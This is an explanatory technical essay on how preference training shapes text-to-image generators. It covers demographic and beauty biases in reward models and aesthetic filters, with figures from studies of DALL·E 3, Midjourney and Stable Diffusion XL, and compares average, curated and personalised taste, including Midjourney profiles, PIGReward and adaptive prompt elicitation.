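Training with a KL penalty and a reward that doesn't depend on gender preserves the gender imbalance a generator learned from its training data. If women appear in 20% of its pictures of doctors before this training, they still appear in 20% afterward.

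Suppose the reward model scores women 0.1 higher and β is 0.05. The odds of generating a woman rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and the share of women rises from 20% to 65%. If the score is 0.1 lower, the share falls from 20% to 3%. The final share depends on the starting share, the bias in the score and the strength of the optimisation, so it isn't possible to tell which of them is responsible from the finished generator alone.

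Human judgment can also affect the starting share through the filters on training images. Taylor and colleagues examined the captions in LAION's aesthetic collection, whose images all score at least 4.5, and measured whether words became more or less common among images that scored 6.5 or more. Of the identity terms they searched for, "woman" and "women" gained the most, with 15,706 mentions among the high-scoring images. Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists also became more common, while those mentioning men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims became less common. "Lesbian" appeared 20 times in the high-scoring set, and "non-binary" did not appear at all.

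These counts are better evidence about gender than about race. The filter kept a larger share of mentions of Asian and African people than of Europeans, but captions seldom mention that someone is White, as Taylor and colleagues note. Their search for "white" would also have matched descriptions of objects, such as a white wall. For gender, a caption that mentions a woman doesn't show how she looks, so the predictor may have favoured glamorous portraits of women without favouring women in general.

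Safety filters can also change the gender balance. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that filters for sexual imagery had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI loosened the broad filter and added narrower ones, partly to reduce this effect.

The votes need a separate test. A researcher can count how often each group wins in pairs of images showing people from different groups, but the result is ambiguous if the generator draws one group better. A generator trained mostly on White faces may draw them with fewer errors, and voters who care only about errors would then appear to prefer White people. Using real photographs, as Mannering and colleagues did in their user study, avoids this problem.

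Researchers can use matched pictures to isolate bias in the score, but to measure the effect of optimisation they need to compare the same generator before and after it, using the same prompts. Ideally, they would also include a control reward unrelated to people, as Abdel Magid and colleagues did with a reward based only on fine detail in the image.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced bias through all these stages, though for video. They examined the votes in HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, the reward models trained on them, and a video generator before and after tuning on those rewards. The prompts described a person doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing, and three vision-language models labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity. Both sets of votes favoured White people and had a gender preference. The reward models amplified these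 preferences, and tuning shifted the generator's gender balance towards the gender each reward model favoured. Tuning also made apparent gender and ethnicity more consistent from frame to frame, which made stereotyped portrayals look more convincing.

Cai and colleagues then changed the mix of people in the preference data, trained new reward models on it and tuned the generator again. They report that this can steer who appears in the videos. This experiment gives the most direct evidence of all these designs that preference data can cause a shift, because the researchers deliberately changed the data and started from the same generator each time.

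### What released products show

Outside researchers can't run such tests on commercial generators, but they can count who appears. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, analysed 1,344 portraits that they made with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL in March and April 2025. They asked for a colour portrait photograph of a "person", a "warm person" or a "competent person", with 64 pictures for each prompt on each platform. These are the shares that showed women:

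| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney 6.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 48% | 88% | 84% | 73% |
| Warm person | 45% | 81% | 88% | 71% |
| Competent person | 28% | 0% | 42% | 23% |

Adding "warm" changed little, but adding "competent" raised the share of men from 27% to 77%. With "competent" added, Stable Diffusion XL produced no women in 64 attempts. Midjourney's 42% did not differ significantly from half.

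The researchers had expected more men than women for "person" and found the opposite. They suggest that companies may have overcorrected for an earlier bias, but that doesn't fit the platforms well, because OpenAI has described a correction for gender and its DALL·E 3 was the closest to an even split. There may instead be more women because portrait photography includes many of them, and aesthetic filtering may have added to that.

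The other 768 pictures came from prompts for a "man" or a "woman", and the men and women differed in pose. Men's faces filled 13% of the image on average and women's 10%, a gap that came mainly from DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Women tilted their heads more (7.7 degrees against 5.6), though not in Midjourney's pictures. Everyone smiled in DALL·E 3's portraits and almost everyone did in Stable Diffusion XL's, with the women smiling more broadly. Only two of Midjourney's 256 subjects smiled. Earlier studies found such differences in paintings, yearbooks and advertisements, so a generator could have learned them from its training images without any preference training.

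Weinmann and colleagues add that Midjourney was the only platform to include people who departed from current beauty standards. They mention this in passing and did not measure it, but it does not fit well with the simple account that votes for beautiful pictures lead to beautiful people, because Midjourney has asked its users for such votes. Its voters may like striking faces as much as pretty ones, or its rating rounds may contain few portraits.

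Findings about the people DALL·E 3 draws depend heavily on the prompts. OpenAI found in early testing that they tended to look White, female and young. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), 86% of the individuals DALL·E 3 drew for prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" were men. Weinmann and colleagues, who used the same model through Microsoft's Bing, got 52% men for "person". Requests from early users, job titles and plain portraits bring out different defaults, and the software that rewrites the prompts may also differ between tests.

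OpenAI wrote in 2023 that DALL·E 3 defaults to people who match "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". It warned that such pictures could make people dissatisfied with their own bodies and make different body types less visible. The research behind this concern is mostly about photographs in the media and on social networks, so applying it to generated faces is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. OpenAI didn't say what caused this default.

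OpenAI has since published less on the subject. The 2025 addendum gave figures for gender, race and skin tone but not for beauty. The *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) give no figures for any of these, though they report tests for sexual, violent and other prohibited content.

### Corrections

A developer can correct the prompt without changing the generator. When a DALL·E 3 request didn't describe the people in it, ChatGPT rewrote it to specify a wider range of people. This raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts met OpenAI's guidelines. A second rewriting step would have raised it to 77.1, but OpenAI left that out, citing speed and user experience. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that weren't human.

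GPT-4o's image generator depicted a wider range of people than DALL·E 3 in OpenAI's tests. In images of individuals, the share who looked White fell from 90% to 67%, and the share who looked Black rose from 0% to 19%. However, the share who looked East Asian fell from 7% to 2%, and men still made up 79%.

That total doesn't show how one-sided the results were for each prompt. OpenAI generated 20 images per prompt, and for 54% of the prompts about individuals, all 20 showed the same gender. OpenAI also reports an entropy of 0.27, on a scale where 0 means all images show one gender and 1 means an even split. A generator that drew 79% men for every prompt would score 0.74, so GPT-4o must have drawn nearly all men for many prompts and nearly all women for some others.

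Other methods intervene inside the generator as it makes the picture. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, steer the denoising process away from regions associated with a biased concept. They tested this for gender, ethnicity and age on images of nurses, firefighters and chief executives, and report that it adds little computation and causes no significant loss of quality. Correcting several traits together is harder. *FairImagen* (2025) found that the fairness scores for gender and race sometimes diverged when its method corrected both at once.

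Mannering and colleagues correct the reward score. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the new score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

They choose β₀ and β₁ to minimise

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

where ‖S − Ŝ‖² measures how far the scores have changed. I(A; Ŝ) is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing how attractive a face is gives no clue to its score. If an attractive face typically scores 2 points more than an unattractive one, β₀ will be somewhere near −2, which takes most of that bonus away.

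The team fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The highest remaining correlation across all the generators and reward models was 0.11. But the same network supplied the attractiveness values for both the correction and the test, so the test would not reveal the network's mistakes. The team also did not train a generator on the corrected score. A generator trained on it might learn to produce faces that people consider attractive but the network does not rate as attractive, and the bonus for attractiveness would then return.

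The correction also does not remove any preference for White faces that is unrelated to attractiveness. It is meant for prompts that don't mention looks, so a request for an unattractive face would need a different rule.

Asking annotators about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference is cheaper and keeps some of the bias out of the data. But the votes would then contain less information about taste, which an aesthetic reward is supposed to learn.

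None of these changes to the score can by itself produce a balanced set of people, because a single picture of a male doctor is neither fair nor unfair. A reward for balance has to score several images together, as the diversity bonuses do. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) makes representative diversity the goal of reinforcement learning.

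### What a fair default would be

Before correcting a generator, someone has to decide who should appear when the prompt doesn't say. Abdel Magid and colleagues ask that optimisation improve the image without changing the person's apparent race or gender. This is sensible for a tool that enhances pictures, since someone who sharpens a portrait doesn't expect a different person. But applying the same rule when training a generator would preserve any racial or gender imbalance already in its images.

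Weinmann and colleagues compare their results with an even split between men and women. For "person" or "competent person", that also roughly matches the population, so there is little reason to dispute it. For occupations, an even split can differ from the real share. Suppose 85% of a country's nurses are women. A tool that shows four pictures would show four women about 52% of the time if it followed the real share, and about 6% of the time if it followed an even split. Following the real share describes the profession more accurately, but an even split does more to suggest that men can be nurses.

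If a generator already matches real proportions, a reward model whose scores track employment figures will push it past them. Suppose the generator shows men in 90% of its pictures of some trade, as in reality. If the reward model scores men 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, training raises their share to 98.5%. The generator then fails both the realistic standard and the equal one.

Real demographic shares also differ from place to place. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that its default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". In 2025 it wrote that its figures don't imply a single correct balance, and that it eventually wants defaults suited to the user's location. Users in Lagos and Seoul who asked for "a doctor" would then see different people. That avoids imposing one country's population on everyone, but it could hide minorities within each country,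 and a user's location is a poor guide to the audience for the picture.

People agree more about prompts that determine who should appear in the image. For example, if the prompt names a historical group, demographic variety is a mistake. OpenAI tests this with prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which DALL·E 3 produced the expected people 92% of the time and GPT-4o 97%.

There are no census figures on attractiveness for an image generator to match. Many people who type "a portrait of a veterinarian" may be happy with an attractive one, and a developer could defend that default as it could a default of sunny weather. The defence is weaker when every veterinarian is young and slim with a symmetrical face, because the pictures then also suggest what a veterinarian should look like. A tool that shows four pictures at once could vary age, build and looks among them.

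## Average taste, a curator's taste or each user's taste

Suppose half of a generator's users rate a muted picture of a bicycle 9 out of 10 and a vivid one 2. The other half do the reverse, and everyone rates a moderate version 6.

| Picture | First half's rating | Second half's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Vivid | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The moderate picture gets the highest average rating, although it is nobody's first choice. A generator trained to maximise the average rating would produce it for everyone, and more ratings from the same public would not change that.

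A vote between any two of these pictures would split the users in half, so a Bradley-Terry reward model would score all three the same, and any small bias in the model would decide what the generator drew. But if even a few people like the moderate picture best, it wins the votes too. If 40% of users prefer muted, 40% vivid and 20% moderate, the moderate picture beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, because users who prefer one extreme choose the moderate picture over the other extreme.

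A developer can accept this compromise, follow the taste of one person or a small team, or try to learn what each user likes.

### The case for average taste

The moderate picture's lowest rating is 6, while half the users rate each of the others 2, which is a good reason to show the moderate one to a user whose taste is unknown. A model trained on average taste also works from a new user's first prompt, and pooling thousands of votes cancels out careless clicks that could mislead a model trained on one person's few choices.

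Krea, a company that makes creative tools, criticised averaging people's tastes in a 2025 write-up quoted at length in *the rise of opinionated models*. It accepts that large, varied datasets help with lettering, anatomy, structure and prompt relevance, where there is a right answer, but calls mixing different people's aesthetic tastes "almost adversarial". Its example is a user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Either user's choices alone could teach a generator their preferred style well, but the merged choices don't favour either style strongly enough to please anyone. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* lists the symptoms of such mixing as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and collapsed colour grading.

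A prompt can ask for a photograph or a drawing, which weakens the example. Averaging does more harm to preferences that people find hard to put into words, such as how soft the light should be or how far off-centre to place the subject. Krea's evidence comes from a generator it built on its own taste. A developer could test the claim directly by training one copy of a generator on mixed votes and another on a single team's votes, then asking people to compare the results.

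### A curator's taste

Krea and Black Forest Labs released that generator, FLUX.1 Krea, in the summer of 2025. According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the team first tuned it on hand-picked images, then applied a preference-training method called TPO to choices collected inside the company. The two stages used fewer than a million images. In these stages, Krea deliberately narrowed the generator's output toward one distinctive look, after an earlier, large-scale stage of training meant to cover as many styles as possible.

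Krea also warned against choosing training images with the LAION predictor, which it found favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright light. It still considers such scorers useful for throwing out bad images.

The best argument for a curator is that one person can prefer the muted picture without having to compromise. In the bicycle example, if the curator's generator is the only one, it does worse than a generator built for average taste, because half the users rate its pictures 9 and half rate them 2. But if a second curator builds a vivid generator and people can choose between the two, everyone gets pictures they rate 9. A curator's taste therefore works best when there are many curators. *the rise of opinionated models* predicts that there will be many as training gets cheaper, and that animation studios, for example, will build generators for their own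 use.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that the generator beat earlier open models in human preference assessments and matched the company's own closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. If the assessors were ordinary users, the curated look did well in the kind of pooled comparison that Krea criticises. Many people may dislike the usual AI look, in which case Krea found a better match for average taste rather than an alternative to it. The assessments compared finished generators, so they don't show how much of the gain came from curation. A reward model trained on pooled votes can still undervalue the curated look. In tests by Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's more polished scenes higher than FLUX Krea's.

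The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* also compares FLUX.1 Krea with OpenAI's generator. Claude described three photographs, and both generators made images from the descriptions. OpenAI's picture of a cat on a cabinet was more correct, but the blogger liked Krea's more, and only OpenAI's portrait had the AI look. This is one person's opinion of three prompts, but the method is useful because earlier, vague prompts had let the generators choose different subjects and backgrounds, which hid the differences in look.

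Krea has since moved away from a single look. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues complain that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, and describe one meant to cover many styles. A small group still influences it, since all the human preference labels in the preference-optimisation stage came from in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pairwise choices drives most of the reinforcement learning. AI Engineer's *Training Krea 2 for creative exploration* (2026), an account of a talk by Krea's Sangwu Lee, notes that such comparisons make the generator more opinionated.

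Krea's prompt rewriter tended to settle on one safe, high-scoring style, so the team added a reward for variety among the images made from each prompt. When the team tried reducing this reward during training, variety quickly collapsed, so they had to keep the reward on throughout. Sangwu Lee's reason for wanting variety is that customers want different things. Someone making a birthday card wants one dependable result, while a studio that doesn't yet know what it wants needs to see several directions. A single curated look doesn't suit the studio, or a card maker who dislikes that look.

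Krea's founders, Perez and Rodriguez, write in *A New Krea* that the company's research aims also include generators that learn each user's taste.

### Midjourney's profiles

Since 2024, Midjourney has offered personalisation, which fills the gaps in a prompt with the user's own preferences instead of the community's, as The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images* explains. To get a profile at launch, users had to pick the image they preferred in at least 200 pairs, or like at least 200 images. Midjourney later cut the minimum to 40, according to its *Profiles and Moodboards*, which says that a profile should be fairly stable by 200 and keep improving noticeably up to 2,000.

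According to Midjourney's *Personalization*, a user applies the profile by adding "--p" to a prompt and sets its strength with the stylize control. Each profile has a short code, and anyone who adds another person's code to a prompt gets that person's style. The code changes as its owner rates more images. Nijijourney's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025) shows two codes combined in one prompt.

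Users can keep several profiles. They can also make a moodboard from uploaded images, without ranking any, and apply it by adding its ID to the prompt. Personalisation has become hard to avoid, since Midjourney requires users to unlock a global profile before using version 8.1, which it released in April 2026 and has since made the default. *Midjourney V8 vs V7*, a user's guide, reports that version 8.2 reads profiles better and builds new ones from a larger pool of images, while profiles made for version 7 still work.

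Midjourney hasn't explained how a profile changes the picture. Old profiles work in new versions, which suggests that a profile stores something independent of any one generator, perhaps the votes themselves, but that is a guess.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), a post by the team behind the anime generator niji・journey. Participants ranked pairs of images, and the team used each person's choices to make new images in many categories. It then shuffled everyone's images together and asked the participants to pick their favourites. They reportedly picked the images made in their own style every time, including some that the team thought dubious. The result is encouraging, but it is hard to weigh because the post gives no figures, including the number of participants.

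The team accidentally found better evidence that people's choices are consistent. They invited ten people to make about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical. The organiser then admitted to filling in for two people who hadn't turned up, so the same person had made all three sets of ratings. If most choices were careless, the three styles should have differed. But this was one person, and 10,000 ratings is far more than most users will ever make.

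### A generator that learns from four pairs

Researchers have tried to get by with much less. Dang, Singh and colleagues, in *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, start from the usual KL-penalised objective but give each user a separate reward, so the best generator for each person is a different reweighting of the same base model. Training a separate copy for each person would be impractical, so they train one generator that takes a description of the user as an extra input:

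1. A vision-language model receives four of the user's past choices, each with its prompt, the preferred image and the rejected one. The program takes a list of numbers from inside that model, called the user embedding.
2. Next to the generator's cross-attention layers for the prompt, the researchers add a second set for the user embedding, then sum the two outputs.
3. They train only the new layers, with the Diffusion-DPO loss. Because the generator receives the user embedding, it can learn to raise the muted picture for one person and the vivid one for another, where ordinary DPO would have to split the difference.
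4. A new user supplies four choices and gets an embedding straight away, without any further training.

This system uses Stable Cascade as its base model and was trained on Pick-a-Pic votes. GPT-4o judged which of two images each user would prefer, after seeing four of that user's choices. The personalised generator beat Stable Cascade 78% of the time for users outside the training data and 83% for users in it.

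Those win rates don't measure how much knowing the user's taste helps, because Stable Cascade had received none of this preference training. A generator trained on everyone's pooled votes might also have beaten it easily. A simple control would be to give the system a stranger's four choices instead of the user's own. If the win rate stayed near 78%, the gain would have little to do with personal taste.

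Dang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary Diffusion-DPO only on three simulated users, each of whom always preferred the image scored higher by one model (CLIP, the aesthetic predictor or HPSv2). The personalised generator won 56%, 87% and 80% of these comparisons, respectively. This shows that one generator can serve several conflicting rewards. But the ordinary version was at a disadvantage because it had learned from real people's votes, not from those three scorers.

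The user embeddings distinguish between people. A classifier choosing among 300 users placed the right one in its top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with about 5% for random guessing. However, Pick-a-Pic users wrote their own prompts, so someone who always asks for anime characters would be easy to recognise without any knowledge of their taste.

### Reward models for one person

A personalised reward model is designed to predict one user's choices. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents one called PIGReward, built from two copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. The first copy reads the user's past choices and writes a reason for each, such as a liking for natural light. The second uses these reasons to write criteria suited to the user and the new pair of images, then scores both images on each criterion and adds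 up the scores. It learned this from about 4,000 worked examples by GPT-4o and needs no retraining for a new user.

The team also created PIGBench, a test in which tastes really differ. GPT-4o expanded each simple prompt into four versions with different styles and content, and a generator drew them. The researchers removed sets that were unlikely to divide people, and 75 users each ranked 5 to 15 of the remaining sets. The table gives the percentage of choices that each scorer predicted correctly on PIGBench and three other collections with records of individual users.

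| Scorer | Uses the person's past choices? | Pick-a-Pic | PIP | PASTA | PIGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | No | 51.0 | 49.6 | 68.4 | 51.9 |
| UnifiedReward | No | 48.5 | 37.5 | 69.9 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 46.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| PIGReward | Yes | 63.8 | 77.8 | 75.4 | 84.9 |

PickScore's 51% on Pick-a-Pic looks wrong, since it reached 70.5% in its developers' own test. The way ties were counted may explain the difference. When ties were counted another way, HPSv2's accuracy on Pick-a-Pic was 7%, far below chance. The reported gap between PIGReward and these older scorers is therefore probably overstated. UnifiedReward and GPT-4o scored nearly the same under both counts, so comparing PIGReward with them is fairer.

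PIGReward's 17-point lead over UnifiedReward on PIGBench is good evidence that using a person's past choices helps when people disagree. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 106 pairs, which would give PIGReward's score a margin of error of roughly 7 points. The benefit would be smaller for ordinary prompts, because the researchers chose these sets to divide opinion. Accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices went from one to eight.

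These results also cast doubt on the judge that Dang and colleagues used. In their test, GPT-4o, given four examples, matched people's choices 83% of the time, but here it scored 46.9% on choices from the same collection. Dang and colleagues dropped every pair on which GPT-4o changed its answer when the images were swapped, which would raise their figure, but probably not by 36 points. Real users should judge the images before anyone relies on the 78%.

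Lee, Heo and Lee also point out that Pick-a-Pic's developers collected it to study general preferences, and that choices don't differ distinctively from one user to another. However good the method, a generator trained on these votes can learn little about personal taste.

### Asking the user

A system can also ask users what they want in a particular image. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who types "an app icon for hiking". The system asks what the main visual element should be and shows pictures of a mountain, a backpack, boots and a trail. The user clicks on one, or on "Other" to type an answer, and the next question depends on that answer. The pictures share a random seed and settings, so they differ mainly in the feature the question is about.

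To choose each question, a language model imagines many complete pictures that the user might have in mind, given the answers so far. The system then scores every possible question by

value = importance × −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the imagined pictures that fit answer i. The sum measures uncertainty. If four answers are equally likely it comes to 1.39, and if one of them has a 97% chance it is only about 0.17. The system therefore skips questions whose answers it can already guess, as well as those that would hardly change the picture.

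The researchers first tested this on design tasks with simulated users, who answered up to 15 questions about a target picture. Measured similarity to the target rose from 0.47 with the original prompt to 0.61, compared with only 0.51 when the prompt was rewritten without asking any questions. But a simpler system that let a language model pick the questions without the formula reached 0.60, so asking questions mattered much more than using the formula to choose them. The gains were largest for interiors and posters, where a short prompt leaves most decisions open, and small for famous landmarks.

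In a study with 128 people working on their own ideas, those who answered questions rated the result as 19.8% closer to what they intended than those who wrote prompts by hand, and they didn't report a heavier workload. This is the only one of these research methods whose main result comes from people judging pictures made for them.

| Method | What the user provides | Main result | Compared with |
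|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney profiles | 40 ratings to start, about 200 for a stable profile | No win rate published | – |
| Personalized Preference Fine-tuning | 4 ranked pairs | 78% of comparisons won for new users, judged by GPT-4o | The base model |
| PIGReward | 5 to 15 ranked sets | 85% of choices predicted on PIGBench | 68% for the best scorer without user data |
| Adaptive Prompt Elicitation | Answers to a few visual questions per task | 19.8% higher rated fit to intention | Writing prompts by hand |

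None of these figures measures how often real users prefer a personalised generator to one trained equally well on average taste, which would be the most useful thing to know.

### How far personalisation answers the objections

An accurate profile solves the problem in the bicycle example, because each half of the users gets the picture it rates 9. Personalisation also lets a minority's preferences count without the minority having to outvote anyone. Whether this works in practice depends first on how much a system can learn about a user's taste from a few choices.

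Suppose a user prefers muted colour but chooses the muted picture only 70% of the time, because other things, such as a malformed hand, also influence the choice. After the user has compared four pairs, there is a 65% chance that the muted picture has won most of them, a 26% chance of a tie and an 8% chance that it has lost most of them. After 40 pairs, the chance that it has won most of them is about 99%. These figures are for one quality, and a person's taste includes many. A model trained on thousands of users can partly make up for having few choices from each one by learning which preferences tend to go together. Another sensible design would start every new user at the average and move towards their own choices as the evidence grows, so average taste is useful even to a developer whose goal is personalisation.

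Taste also depends on the task. Someone who likes muted pictures at home may need a vivid one for a children's party, and for the bicycle shop's poster the customers' taste matters more than the designer's. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method picks a user's four examples at random, whatever the new prompt is about. Midjourney's multiple profiles help if users choose the right one. Asking users questions handles a change of task best, but it takes a few clicks each time.

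The niji team found that style and subject are hard to separate. The profiles that produced the most handsome men all belonged to women, and cat lovers' profiles produced distinctive images for the prompt "a cat in pajamas". The team warns that someone who votes only for pictures of women will get a style that draws men badly, and advises users to look for the best picture in every category, including ones they don't care about.

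Personalisation leaves many of the base model's biases in place. Because it only reweights that model's output, a very rare style can stay rare even for a user who loves it. If one picture in 10,000 has the style and the user's reward for it is 1 higher, then with β at 0.25 its share rises to only about half a percent. The user may also never get to vote for the style, because the voting pairs contain only what existing generators draw. Similarly, if every veterinarian in those pairs is young and slim, a profile built from the user's votes can't reflect a wish to see an older one.

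A user's profile can override their request, just as average taste can. When Dang and colleagues added a written description of the user's taste to the prompt, the generator often followed the description and neglected the original prompt. A user who usually likes bright pictures but asks for a bleak one needs a generator that follows instructions, and a more accurate profile of their past taste could make the picture worse.

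Finally, personalisation can narrow what one person sees. A user who picks woodcuts over photographs 60% of the time has only a mild preference, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If the base model draws both equally often and β is 0.1, the trained generator will draw woodcuts 98% of the time, which repeats the averaging problem within a single person. If the user then rates images made with that profile, photographs will hardly appear, and the mistake will carry over into the next profile. A generator could avoid this by regularly including pictures from outside the profile, or by keeping a reward for variety, as Krea did with its prompt rewriter.

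The niji team wonders whether users' personal styles will drift apart as people share odder ones, or converge because everyone can copy them. Shared codes make both possible. If thousands of people adopt one popular code, they get the taste of the person it came from, who may never have meant to be a curator, rather than their own.
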